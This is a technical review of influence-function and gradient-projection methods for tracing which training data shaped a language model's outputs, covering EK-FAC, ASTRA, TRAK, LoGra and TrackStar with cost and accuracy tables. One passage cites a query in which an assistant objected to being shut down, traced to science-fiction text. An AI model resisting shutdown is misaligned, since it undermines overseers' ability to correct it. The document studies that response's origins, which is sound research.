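Query batching helps only when the queries are ready at the same time, because a later query requires another pass. Saving the training gradients would avoid that, but a rough calculation shows why the researchers decided against it. At two bytes per number, the gradient for 35 billion feed-forward parameters takes up 70 GB, so ten million gradients would fill 700 petabytes. Reading one gradient from a disk at 5 GB per second would take 14 seconds. Recomputing it for a 512-token sequence takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations, or under two seconds on a processor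 that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second.

Keeping only the inputs and output gradients for each token would reduce storage to about 5.5 GB per sequence. Reading them from disk would then be slightly faster than recomputing them, but ten million sequences would still take up 55 petabytes. Grosse and colleagues also doubted that projecting gradients to a few dimensions would work, because the inverse curvature makes most directions roughly equally important.

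### Validation

Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the local version of retraining that influence functions approximate. The small-scale tests used two regression datasets and three image datasets: handwritten digits, clothing, and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they chose ten test examples, predicted the effect of 500 random training examples on each, and compared the predictions with the PBRF.

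EK-FAC and LiSSA correlated better with the PBRF than plain gradient products did, and performed similarly to each other on these datasets and on the 810-million-parameter language model. EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA over the ten test examples, even including the time to fit it. In his talk, Grosse said that the team first considered EK-FAC a naive baseline because such a fast computation seemed unlikely to be accurate.

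Bao and colleagues ran a separate comparison on a language model with only about 1.6 million parameters. As a reference they used conjugate gradient, another iterative solver, which converges faster than LiSSA but copes badly with small random batches. They scored 500 candidates for each of ten queries:

| Method | Rank correlation with the reference | Preparation | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
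| Conjugate gradient | Reference | None | 15 minutes |
| LiSSA | 0.52 | None | 75 minutes |
| EK-FAC, all layers analysed | 0.61 | 70 minutes | 3.6 seconds |
| EK-FAC, feed-forward layers only | 0.52 | 68 minutes | 2.6 seconds |
| Plain gradient products | 0.22 | None | 5.8 seconds |

Including preparation, EK-FAC takes less total compute than conjugate gradient by the fifth query and less than LiSSA by the first. A correlation of 0.61 with the reference still leaves a lot of disagreement, even though both methods are meant to evaluate the same formula.

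Neither set of tests compares the scores with actual training on a large model. The best evidence of that kind concerns word order. Grosse and colleagues found that a training sequence had a significant influence only when the words related to the prompt came before those related to the completion. For an English-to-Mandarin translation query on the 52-billion-parameter model, a bilingual text had an influence of 0.116 with the English first and 0.030 with the Mandarin first. The second figure is close to the 0.020 for a text in Mandarin alone.

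In his talk, Grosse cited later experiments in which other researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts stated in one order. When they tested the reverse order, the correct answer was no more likely than chance. This result supports a general pattern in the influence scores, but not the ranking of individual sequences.

### Limits of the 52-billion-parameter study

The scores cover only the feed-forward layers. Grosse and colleagues argue that these hold most of the parameters and, according to earlier research, much of a model's factual knowledge. Bao and colleagues tested a tiny model in which the attention layers held 25 per cent of the analysed parameters and accounted for 14.5 per cent of the total influence. They consider it reasonable to leave out attention layers for large models, although doing so lowered the correlation from 0.61 to 0.52 and eliminated EK-FAC's accuracy advantage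 over LiSSA.

All the candidates were 512-token sequences, so the study provides little evidence about what models learn from longer contexts. All four models were only pretrained, although many queries were responses from a fine-tuned assistant larger than any of them. The results therefore concern how a model became able to produce a response during pretraining, not why the assistant chose that response. Grosse and colleagues expect fine-tuning to be harder to analyse, because the final parameters depend heavily on the optimiser's path through a large space of equally good solutions.

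Running the search on a smaller model would take less compute, but it can produce very different results. One query was a response in which the assistant objected to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential sequences shared short strings of words with the response but had little or no connection in meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top two were a scene from a science-fiction novel with the computer HAL and a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert. Grosse and colleagues were unsure how far their conclusions would apply even to the full-sized assistant.

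### Improving the inverse with ASTRA

More computing time can't make EK-FAC's answer more accurate, because the error comes from its simplifying assumptions. LiSSA can approach the exact answer, but slowly. Wang and colleagues combined the two in an algorithm called ASTRA. It starts from EK-FAC's corrected query gradient, x, and then repeats three steps:

1. Multiply x by the damped Gauss-Newton curvature, estimated on a random batch without EK-FAC's assumptions.
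2. Subtract the result from the original query gradient. The difference would be zero if x were exact.
3. Multiply the difference by EK-FAC's inverse and add a fraction of the result to x.

EK-FAC's inverse enlarges the steps in low-curvature directions, where LiSSA converges most slowly. ASTRA needed 200 repetitions in most of the experiments and 300 on GPT-2, the largest model tested.

Its linear datamodeling score (LDS), a measure of accuracy, was higher than EK-FAC's in almost every setting. The largest gain was on ResNet-9, an image classifier, where the LDS rose from 0.25 to 0.6 after the researchers averaged scores over several training runs. Language models are unlikely to gain as much, because ResNet-9 uses convolution layers, for which EK-FAC makes additional assumptions that don't apply to a transformer, the standard design for language models. A developer also can't repeat a frontier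 model's pretraining several times just to average the scores.

Wang and colleagues describe the added computation as relatively small, but this depends on the number of candidates. On GPT-2, 300 repetitions with batches of 16 processed 4,800 sequences per query, slightly more than the 4,656 in the whole training set. On the digit images, each query processed 51,200 examples from a set of 6,144. In a scan of ten million sequences, 50 queries at 4,800 sequences each would process 240,000, or only 2.4 per cent of the scan, although each curvature product takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Nobody has shown that so few repetitions or such small batches would be enough for a 52-billion-parameter model.

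The same researchers also tested which directions matter for accuracy by removing those with the lowest curvature from the corrected query gradient. The LDS fell on the digit and clothing images, so a storage method that keeps only the high-curvature directions could discard useful information.

### From pretraining data to a fine-tuned model

Bao and colleagues extended EK-FAC to ask which pretraining examples influenced a fine-tuned model. They assume that fine-tuning keeps the parameters close to their pretrained values. In the two pairs of models they checked, the distance between the two sets of parameters was at most 8 per cent of the length of the pretrained parameter vector. Apart from its sign, their formula is

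influence = (query gradient)ᵀ × (fine-tuning curvature)⁻¹ × (pretraining curvature)⁻¹ × (training gradient)

The method takes the query gradient from the fine-tuned model and the training gradient from the pretrained one, so it needs two EK-FAC fits and twice the storage for curvature.

The order of multiplication greatly affects the amount of computation. Bao and colleagues apply the fine-tuning inverse to the query and the pretraining inverse to each candidate, which is practical for the short lists of candidates they select in advance. But in a layer with 8,192 inputs and 32,768 outputs, applying the pretraining inverse to the gradient of one 512-token candidate takes about 53 times as much arithmetic as computing that gradient. Applying both inverses to the query would give the same score without this extra arithmetic for each candidate.

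One test of the method used BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters, and checked whether the method could find sentences that stated the facts in each query. With light damping, it did better than influence functions that use only the fine-tuned model. With the heaviest damping tested, the gap was small. Even the best results across all settings were far from perfect retrieval.

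They also tried the method on dolly-v2-3b, a 3-billion-parameter model that had wrongly answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The most influential Wikipedia article was relevant but contradicted this answer, describing a similar cookie made in Japan in the 19th century.

### Later use on large models

In 2026, Heo and colleagues ran EK-FAC on fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They used its scores on uncompressed gradients as the reference for judging methods that store compressed gradients. Researchers have run EK-FAC on models with more than 52 billion parameters, including one with 110 billion, but only after projecting the gradients.

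Uncompressed EK-FAC takes a lot of memory and computation even for much smaller models. In *dattri-LLM*'s tests on OLMo-3-7B, the full-size version used 139 GB of memory, and its scores had a correlation of 0.40 with the effects of leaving out single sequences. Projecting to 64 numbers on each side of a layer reduced the memory to 40 GB and made the calculation 27 times as fast, but the correlation fell to 0.30. Projection made little difference to accuracy in the other two set-ups, and in one the projected version scored slightly higher, at 0.70 against 0.66.

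## Projecting gradients to a size that can be stored

EK-FAC needs another gradient pass for every new batch of queries. With random projection, a developer can instead compute each candidate's gradient once and save a shrunken version in a gradient index. For each later query, the developer only has to compute the query's gradient, shrink it in the same way, and read the index.

### How random projection works

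Comparing two gradients means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives their inner product. Random projection replaces both gradients with much shorter lists of numbers that have roughly the same inner product.

To produce one number in the short list, the software picks a random plus or minus sign for each position, applies the signs to the vector, and adds up the entries. It uses the same signs for every vector. Take x = (2, 1, 0, 1) and y = (1, 1, 2, 0), which have an inner product of 3:

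| Signs | Sum for x | Sum for y | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + − | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| + − − + | 2 | −2 | −4 |

Averaging the two products gives an estimate of 2, whereas the true inner product is 3. Over all 16 possible sign patterns, the estimates average exactly 3. Entries in the same position carry the same sign, which cancels when they are multiplied, so together they always contribute 3. Entries in different positions carry unrelated signs, so their contributions are as likely to be positive as negative and average to zero.

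The projection error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of entries in each projected vector. For two unrelated vectors of length 1, the typical error is about 1/√k, or 0.016 when k is 4,096, regardless of how many entries the original vectors had. An error of that size hardly affects a strong match, but it can scramble the order of the many candidates that are nearly unrelated to the query.

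The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) guarantees that a projection can preserve every pairwise distance among n vectors to within a fraction ε, with a projected dimension k that grows only in proportion to log(n)/ε². *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (2023) points out that a user may care less about the worst pair than about most pairs. In its tests on an image classifier and the language model BERT-base, the frequency of errors in gradient similarity fell exponentially with their size.

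### TRAK

Park and colleagues built TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) on this idea. It has five steps:

1. **Linearise the model.** The output under study is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct answer. TRAK replaces this output with a straight-line approximation around the trained parameters. The network then becomes a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with gradients as its inputs. Statisticians have had a good formula for leaving one example out of a logistic regression since 1981.
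2. **Project the gradients.** TRAK flattens each gradient into one long list covering the whole network and projects it to k numbers, written φ.
3. **Correct for curvature.** If Φ is the table of projected gradients, with one row per training example, then ΦᵀΦ is a k × k version of the Gauss-Newton matrix. The score is φ(query)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(candidate) × (1 − p), where p is the model's probability for the candidate's correct answer. The last factor gives more weight to candidates that the model finds hard.
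4. **Average over several models**, each trained on a different random subset of the data.
5. **Set small scores to zero.** This helped only on tasks with more than two classes.

The third step, the curvature correction, is essential. Removing it cut the linear datamodeling score (LDS) from 0.499 to 0.056 on a task of telling cats from dogs.

Park and colleagues compared TRAK with datamodels, the method that trains thousands of models on random subsets and fits a linear predictor to their outputs. Times are in minutes on one A100 processor, and QNLI is a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question:

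| Task | TRAK: models | TRAK: minutes | TRAK: LDS | Datamodels: models | Datamodels: minutes | Datamodels: LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 5 | 3 | 0.203 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 20 | 20 | 0.271 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
| QNLI, with BERT-base | 10 | 640 | 0.416 | 20,000 | 176,000 | 0.344 |
| ImageNet images | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.145 |

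TRAK was more accurate in each row and 125 to 275 times as fast. Training even more models can make datamodels more accurate than TRAK. Influence functions with the older LiSSA solver, applied only to the last layer, took 18,000 minutes on QNLI and scored 0.114.

The same researchers also fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, on about 1.56 million short passages and traced facts it had learned. TRAK was worse than BM25, a keyword search method, at finding passages that stated each fact. But when the researchers removed the 500 passages TRAK ranked highest for each of 50 facts and fine-tuned again, accuracy on those facts fell by 34 per cent, compared with 10 per cent when they removed BM25's top 500. Removing every passage labelled as stating the facts lowered accuracy by only 12 per cent, so TRAK had evidently found passages that taught the model the facts without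 stating them. Each test of finding passages that stated a fact included only 300 unrelated passages, and TRAK did badly when other researchers later tested it on a far larger candidate set.

### Why TRAK becomes too expensive for large models

The projection matrix has one row for each number kept and one column for each parameter. For a model with 300 million parameters and a projection dimension of 1,024, it would take up more than a terabyte. Park and colleagues avoided storing it by writing a GPU program that generates the random entries on demand. This was over 200 times as fast as generating the matrix one block at a time.

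Generating the projection matrix's entries instead of storing them saves memory but doesn't reduce the arithmetic. Each parameter's gradient still requires one multiplication and one addition for each of the k outputs. With k = 4,096, that is 8,192 operations per parameter for each sequence, whereas computing the gradient of a 512-token sequence takes about 3,072 per parameter. The projection would therefore take more than twice as many operations as the gradient.

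TRAK also needs the full gradient before it can project it. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that gradient takes up 32 GB at four bytes per number. Choe and colleagues found that TRAK ran out of memory on models with more than a billion parameters, even on processors with 80 GB of memory. They attribute this to the projection matrix, but TRAK's GPU program doesn't store that matrix, so the full-size gradients may be as much of an obstacle.

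Averaging over models is even less feasible, because TRAK requires a training run and a gradient pass for each one. Pretraining ten models on half the corpus each would take five times the compute of the original pretraining. Using fewer models lowers accuracy. As the number of models increases to 100, the LDS rises from 0.271 to 0.413 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.416 to 0.589 on QNLI.

Several checkpoints from one run can partly replace separate runs. On CIFAR-10, 100 checkpoints from five runs scored 0.329, slightly below the 0.355 for 100 separate runs. However, that test did not include fewer than five runs, and the developer of a frontier model usually has one.

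### LoGra's two-sided projection

LoGra (Choe et al., posted in 2024 and published at NeurIPS 2025) works with a single trained model. For a layer with I inputs and O outputs, the weight gradient is an O × I matrix, the sum over tokens of gaᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output and a is the layer's input.

TRAK treats such a grid as one long list, so projecting it to D numbers takes a matrix with D·I·O entries. LoGra instead multiplies the grid by a small random matrix on each side. P_in shortens the inputs from I numbers to d₁, and P_out shortens the output gradients from O numbers to d₂:

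P_out (g₁a₁ᵀ + … + g_T·a_Tᵀ) P_inᵀ = (P_out g₁)(P_in a₁)ᵀ + … + (P_out g_T)(P_in a_T)ᵀ

The left side is the projection of the full gradient. The right side gives the same result by projecting each vector first, so the software only builds a d₂ × d₁ matrix. The two projection matrices have d₁·I + d₂·O entries in total, and the layer's projection dimension is D = d₁·d₂.

This projection still preserves inner products on average. Each stored number is a sum over the whole grid, with each weight's entry multiplied by one random sign for its input and one for its output. The resulting signs are not independent of one another, so the errors are larger than with a flat projection of the same size.

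In Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, one of the feed-forward layers has 4,096 inputs and 14,336 outputs, and so 58.7 million parameters. Keeping 64 numbers on each side gives:

| | Flat projection | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the projection matrices | 4,096 × 58.7 million | 64 × 4,096 and 64 × 14,336 |
| Entries | 241 billion | 1.18 million |
| Memory at four bytes per entry | 962 GB | 4.7 MB |
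| Numbers stored per sequence | 4,096 | 4,096 |

Choe and colleagues estimate that the projection matrices for the whole model take up about 1 GB, compared with 128 TB for a flat projection to 4,000 numbers.

LoGra uses part of this saving to store a larger index. TRAK kept between 4,000 and 20,000 numbers for the entire network in most of its experiments, while LoGra keeps 4,096 for each layer. Llama-3-8B has 224 attention and feed-forward layers, so LoGra stores about 918,000 numbers per sequence, which take up 1.8 MB at two bytes each. The full gradient would take up 16 GB.

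The curvature correction also happens after projection. LoGra averages the products of the projected gradients to get a D × D matrix for each layer, then inverts it. The matrix doesn't rely on K-FAC's assumption that a layer's inputs and output gradients are unrelated, but it captures curvature only in the directions that the projection kept. *Under the Influence* (November 2026), an evaluation of influence functions, still uses this combination of two-sided projection and projected curvature.

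*GraSS* speeds up the projection by making it sparse. It first keeps a subset of the gradient's entries, then adds each remaining entry, with a random sign, to a single position in the compressed list. The amount of arithmetic doesn't depend on the list's length, so a larger projection dimension takes more storage but no more projection time.

### LogIX

Choe and colleagues released LoGra as part of LogIX, a software package that logs gradients much as ordinary logging software logs the training loss. The user adds a few lines to an existing training script. LogIX then attaches hooks, which are functions that the PyTorch framework runs automatically whenever a chosen layer does its forward or backward calculation. The hooks record gradients and update the curvature statistics.

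LogIX computes projected gradients by attaching three small matrices in sequence alongside each layer. The first is P_in, the second contains only zeros, and the third is the transpose of P_out. The zeros keep the added matrices from changing the model's output. The gradient of the second matrix is exactly the projected gradient, so PyTorch's normal backward pass computes it without special code.

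The rest of LogIX mostly moves data. It writes the index to memory-mapped files, which a program can read without copying the data through the operating system's buffers. It reads them in order, because every query uses every entry, and loads the next batch while the processor scores the current one. It can also move curvature statistics to ordinary memory when a layer isn't using them.

The logix-project page on GitHub gives a compression ratio of 1,000 to 100,000. It also lists support for FSDP, PyTorch's tool for splitting a model across processors, but the *dattri-LLM* benchmark ran LogIX without splitting the model.

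### The 6,500-fold speed-up

The headline claim for LoGra is a throughput up to 6,500 times that of EK-FAC on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a billion tokens of candidate text. Choe and colleagues measured both methods on one A100 with 80 GB of memory:

| | EK-FAC | LoGra, small batches | LoGra, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preparation** | | | |
| Tokens per second | 1,740, then 419 | 3,430 | 4,696 |
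| Processor memory | 71 GB, then 80 GB | 23 GB | 79 GB |
| Storage | 89 GB | 3.5 TB | 3.5 TB |
| **Scoring** | | | |
| Queries per batch | 4 | 4 | 256 |
| Query–candidate pairs per second | 12.2 | 1,600 | 79,004 |
| Processor memory | 75 GB | 14 GB | 15 GB |

EK-FAC has two preparation speeds because its fit runs text through the model twice.

The figure of 6,500 is 79,004 divided by 12.2. It covers only scoring, not the time to build the index. EK-FAC has to compute every candidate's gradient during scoring, while LoGra has already computed them. The two methods also used different batch sizes. When both scored four queries at once, LoGra was 131 times as fast, and the remaining factor of about 49 came from LoGra scoring 256 at once.

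Including the index gives a fairer picture of the total cost. Choe and colleagues estimate that EK-FAC would take 11,300 GPU-hours to score 256 queries against the billion tokens, which implies about two million sequences of 512 tokens. At the measured speeds, the GPU-hours would be:

| | EK-FAC | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Build the index | None | 59 |
| Score 4 queries | 178 | 1.4 |
| Score 256 queries | 11,300 | 1.8 |
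| Total for 4 queries | 178 | 61 |
| Total for 256 queries | 11,300 | 61 |

These totals leave out the EK-FAC fit, which can use a sample of the data. By these totals, LoGra's advantage is about threefold for one batch of four queries and 185-fold for 256 queries. It approaches 6,500-fold only as thousands more queries reuse the index.

EK-FAC could also score faster than it did here if it used the rank-32 query compression from Grosse and colleagues, which would let it score 256 queries in one pass. At the same three sequences per second, it would score up to 780 pairs per second, and LoGra's speed advantage would shrink to about a hundredfold.

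Storage is cheap by comparison, at least at this scale. Choe and colleagues give cloud prices of about $4 an hour for an A100 and $0.03 an hour for a terabyte of disk. At those prices, building the index would cost about $240 and storing it about $2.50 a day, so storage would cost as much as building after roughly three months. They had enough compute for a larger search but not enough disk, and say that with a petabyte they could have covered more than 100 billion tokens.

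### Accuracy

Choe and colleagues report no accuracy score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, because measuring one would require retraining the model. They tested accuracy on two small image classifiers and GPT-2, using the LDS and also retraining the models after removing the top-ranked examples. LoGra scored slightly lower than EK-FAC but clearly higher than plain gradient products and a comparison of the models' internal representations. It also beat TRAK, which they ran only on the image tasks.

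Those tests kept 128 numbers on each side of a layer. For Llama, the researchers halved this to 64 to save disk space, even though its layers are much larger. The index kept one number for every 144 parameters in GPT-2's feed-forward layers, but only one for every 14,336 in Llama's. The small-scale results may therefore overstate LoGra's accuracy on the larger model.

For Llama, the researchers judged LoGra by reading the texts it ranked highest. For text Llama generated about an invented device for controlling dreams, the top result was an article about research on lucid dreaming. For a generated tweet about environmental damage, it was an advertisement for a safe-driving contest in Seattle. The researchers suggest that the candidate set may have lacked relevant text. The set was a billion-token sample of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, which they only suppose was in Llama's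 training data. Even if all of the sample was, it would make up less than 0.01 per cent of the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained the model.

Sequences with unusually large gradients also tended to dominate the rankings, so the researchers divided each sequence's score by a measure of its influence on itself.

### The projection dimension and the curvature matrix

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the usual justification for projection, concerns distances between gradients. Influence scores also depend on the inverse of a curvature matrix, and projection changes that matrix before it is inverted. In *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) worked out how large the projection dimension must be to preserve the scores.

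Without damping, a projection can guarantee accurate scores only if it keeps every direction that the training gradients span. A large network's gradients usually span about as many directions as there are training examples. TRAK uses 4,000 dimensions for 50,000 QNLI examples, far too few to meet this condition, so no general guarantee covers its good results there.

Damping lowers the projection dimension needed. Choe and colleagues show that a direction with curvature c contributes to the damped score with a weight of c/(c + λ), where λ is the damping, so directions with curvature far below λ contribute little. Hu and colleagues prove that the necessary projection dimension depends on the sum of these weights, called the effective dimension. For example, if five directions have curvatures of 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and the damping is 1, the effective dimension is 2.5. In real networks,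 curvature drops quickly from the highest-curvature directions to the rest, so the effective dimension can be far below the number of training examples.

LoGra's two-sided projection has a similar guarantee but requires more storage to meet it. Halving the permitted error multiplies the required dimension by four in a flat projection. In a two-sided projection, it multiplies the dimension of each side by four, so there are sixteen times as many numbers to store. The projection also adds a separate error when part of the query gradient lies in directions where no training gradient has a component. That part doesn't affect the result of the exact formula, but projection mixes it with the rest.

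Choosing the projection directions by curvature could reduce the number needed. Choe and colleagues replaced the random matrices with the top eigenvectors from K-FAC. This improved accuracy on both image tasks but gave relatively poor results on GPT-2, possibly because their version of K-FAC wasn't designed for transformers. They used random matrices for the large models.

In practice, accuracy still depends heavily on the projection dimension. Li and colleagues ran LoGra on GPT-2 small at three sizes. The table adds the curvature matrix for one feed-forward layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, at four bytes per number:

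| Numbers kept on each side | Projection dimension, D | Index for the whole model | Curvature matrix for this layer | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 and 96 | 2,304 | 36 GiB | 21 MB | 0.137 |
| 48 and 192 | 9,216 | 144 GiB | 340 MB | 0.214 |
| 96 and 384 | 36,864 | 575 GiB | 5.4 GB | 0.312 |
| 192 and 768 | 147,456 | About 2,300 GiB | 87 GB | Not run |

Doubling the numbers on both sides makes the index four times as large and the curvature matrix, which has D² entries, sixteen times as large. The curvature matrix in the last row would exceed the memory of an 80 GB processor even for a single layer of a very small model. Li and colleagues put the practical limit at a projection dimension of roughly 100,000 per layer, even when the software handles each layer separately.

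On Llama-3-8B, projecting to 64 numbers per side, as LoGra does, gives a curvature matrix of 67 MB per layer, or 15 GB for all 224 layers. At 256 per side, each matrix would be 17 GB and the full set 3.8 TB, while the index for a billion tokens would grow to about 56 TB. At 512 per side, a single layer's matrix would be 275 GB. Low-rank and one-bit storage can shrink the index, but the D × D curvature matrix stays the same size unless the method also approximates it.

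## Indexing a whole pretraining corpus

Choe and colleagues ran LoGra on a billion tokens and lacked the disk space for more. Chang and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched 160 times as much text with their method, TrackStar. They pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model only on C4, a public collection of English web pages, and then built a gradient index of all 365 million passages, so the search covered the model's entire training set.

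### How TrackStar compresses and corrects a gradient

TrackStar converts the gradient of each passage, and of each query, into 65,536 numbers in four steps:

1. Divide each parameter's gradient by its typical size during training.
2. Shorten the result by random projection.
3. Correct it for curvature.
4. Scale the resulting vector to length 1.

The influence score is the inner product of two such vectors. Since both have length 1, the score is the cosine of the angle between them. As a formula, the vector for an example is

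R^(−1/2) × P × (gradient ÷ √V), scaled to length 1

where V is the average squared gradient of each parameter (its second moment), P is the projection and R is a curvature matrix.

The first step stops a few parameters from dominating the inner product. Without it, a parameter whose gradients are usually 100 times as large as another's would contribute 10,000 times as much. Dividing both vectors by √V divides each term of the product by V, which is a curvature correction that ignores interactions between parameters. Adafactor, the optimiser that Chang and colleagues used, already estimates V to set the size of its training steps. The division has to come before the projection because each projected number combines the gradients of many parameters.

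For the second step, TrackStar uses the same two-sided projection as LoGra but applies it to groups of layers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers, it joins the gradients of each block of four consecutive layers, keeping attention and feed-forward layers separate, and projects each of the 16 resulting groups to 64 × 64 numbers. LoGra keeps that many numbers for each weight matrix, so it stores about 14 times as many per sequence for a model of this size.

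The curvature matrix in the third step has one block of 4,096 × 4,096 entries per group. At four bytes per entry, the blocks total about 1.1 GB, compared with 17 GB for a single matrix covering all 65,536 dimensions. Applying the inverse square root of R to both vectors gives the same inner product as applying the full inverse to one of them.

Chang and colleagues found that the usual curvature matrix left one problem unsolved. Their queries follow templates, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", and many of the top-ranked passages resembled the template but had nothing to do with the fact. They therefore mixed in a second matrix, computed from the query gradients:

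R = λ × R_query + (1 − λ) × R_train

The template produces large gradients in the same directions for many queries, and the inverse of the mixed matrix downweights those directions. The researchers set λ to 0.99 for C4, which downweights roughly 1,000 of the 65,536 directions. Using the query matrix alone would give too much weight to directions that are rare in the task, and with too few queries the matrix might have no inverse.

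Mixing makes each score depend on the other queries in the set. It also adds work for each new task. The stored projections remain valid, but the new matrix changes the length of each corrected vector, so the software has to read the whole index again to rescale the vectors. This takes about 5 × 10⁸ operations per passage, which is negligible compared with the 2 × 10¹³ needed to compute the gradient.

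### What each correction adds

Chang and colleagues tested the corrections on 5,415 facts and a separate collection of 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. For each fact, an average of 2.5 sentences are labeled as stating it. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures how high the first labeled sentence appears in the results. A fact scores 1 if that sentence is in first place, 0.5 if second and 0.1 if tenth, and the MRR is the average over all the facts. The tail-patch score measures the effect of training the model for one step on each retrieved sentence.

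| Second moments | Curvature matrix | Unit length | MRR | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | No | 0.064 | +0.35% |
| No | None | Yes | 0.266 | +0.65% |
| No | Training gradients | Yes | 0.290 | +0.85% |
| Yes | None | Yes | 0.300 | +0.71% |
| Yes | Training gradients | Yes | 0.295 | +0.87% |
| Yes | Mixed | Yes | 0.365 | +0.90% |

Scaling to unit length makes the largest difference. Using both the second moments and the ordinary curvature matrix is little better than using one, since both approximate the same curvature. The mixed matrix mainly improves the MRR.

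Normalising gradients to unit length matters even more on C4, where passages can be up to 2,048 tokens long. Without it, TrackStar's ranking tends to favour long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. Adding it to gradients already corrected by second moments raised the MRR from 0.003 to 0.252 and the tail-patch score from +0.04% to +1.95%. Adding the mixed matrix then raised the MRR to 0.338 and the tail-patch score to +2.11%.

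The improvement in the tail-patch score is surprising in theory, because scaling penalises passages with large gradients, which change the model a lot in general, while the tail-patch score should favour them. Chang and colleagues conclude that the corrections remove noise. Scaling has a drawback for very short texts, however, because a single name can make up most of their gradient. *Under the Influence* reports that 22 per cent of the top-ranked sentences for factual queries were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23", and attributes this to unit scaling.

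### The arithmetic of an 87 TB index

Each passage takes up 65,536 × 4 = 262,144 bytes. All 365 million passages take up 95.7 trillion bytes, or 87 TB if a terabyte is counted as 2^40 bytes, which matches the size Chang and colleagues report. The average passage has about 438 tokens, so the index uses about 600 bytes per token. The text itself can be stored in two bytes per token, because the tokeniser has a vocabulary of 32,000.

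| | Per passage | Per token | All of C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, as token numbers | 877 bytes | 2 bytes | 0.32 TB |
| TrackStar index | 262 KB | 598 bytes | 95.7 TB |
| Uncompressed gradients, four bytes per number | 32 GB | 73 MB | 11.7 million TB |

The index is therefore about 300 times as large as the text, even though it keeps only one number for every 122,000 parameters.

A projection dimension of 65,536 was probably too small for the largest model. Chang and colleagues varied the dimension for models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. At 65,536, accuracy had begun to level off for the two smaller models but was still rising for the largest, and the researchers stopped there because of memory limits. If the necessary dimension grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which nobody has tested, the 8-billion-parameter model would need eight times the storage,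 or about 770 TB, to match the 1-billion-parameter model's ratio of dimensions to parameters. Tracing facts may also need more dimensions than other tasks, because the compressed gradients have to distinguish a huge number of people and places.

Building the index takes a gradient pass over 160 billion tokens, or about 7.7 × 10²¹ operations at the usual 6 per parameter per token. That is half the compute of training, because the model trained on C4 twice. The pass would take about 9,500 GPU-hours on A100 processors at the speed Choe and colleagues measured for LoGra on a model of the same size. At the cloud prices they give, the pass would cost around $38,000 and storing the index about $2,100 a month. Comparing all 5,415 queries with every passage takes about 0.003 per cent as much arithmetic as the gradient pass.

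### Influence compared with keyword and embedding search

Searching for similar text is far cheaper than searching gradients. BM25 ranks passages by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. Gecko, an embedding model from Google, represents the meaning of each passage as 768 numbers, about an eighty-fifth as many as TrackStar stores. Neither uses the language model under study. Chang and colleagues ran both on all of C4, using another language model to judge whether each retrieved passage stated the fact:

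| Method | MRR | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 is much better at finding passages that state a fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raises the probability of the correct answer 2.5 times as much. Poor retrieval by BM25 can't explain this gap, because in the Wikipedia test a training step on sentences labelled as stating the fact gave a tail-patch score of +0.52%, compared with +0.90% for the passages TrackStar retrieved. Text search is therefore better for a developer who wants to know where a claim appears in the training data. TrackStar is more useful for finding the passages that make the model more likely to give an answer, which may be different ones.

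Many of TrackStar's top passages support an answer indirectly. At least part of the answer appears in 62 per cent of them, which could make the model more likely to produce that answer regardless of the question. When the model gave Dutch as a poet's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. For a question about where an Ethiopian runner died, TrackStar retrieved a page about a professor with the same first name, perhaps because the model was guessing the place from the name. Other results are plainly noise, such as the page about a video-game podcast that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was founded.

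The same search can help explain errors. Chang and colleagues looked up 1,592 of the model's answers that were marked wrong, and found a passage supporting the answer in 28.5 per cent of cases. Many of these answers were correct alternatives. For example, the model had described Ricky Gervais as an actor, while the dataset listed him as a comedian.

The tail-patch test starts from the finished model and probably favours gradient methods such as TrackStar. If the model learned a common fact early in training, the passages that taught it may produce almost no gradient by the end. Chang and colleagues suggest this as one reason why, for the most frequent facts, fewer of the top-ranked passages state the fact.

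As a check, *Under the Influence* removed the training sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, along with many that mentioned only one, and trained a second model from scratch. On Wikipedia text, accuracy on facts that appeared often enough to learn fell from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. The filter probably missed some sentences, but the small drop suggests that models can often answer correctly without a sentence that states the fact.

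They then took the facts that only the first model had learned and tested whether influence functions could find the removed sentences. To isolate each fact, they subtracted a sentence's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one. TrackStar did best on facts, but at most 35 per cent of its top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact. K-FAC, applied to compressed gradients, did best on four grammatical patterns, with up to 86 per cent of its top ten sentences containing the pattern.

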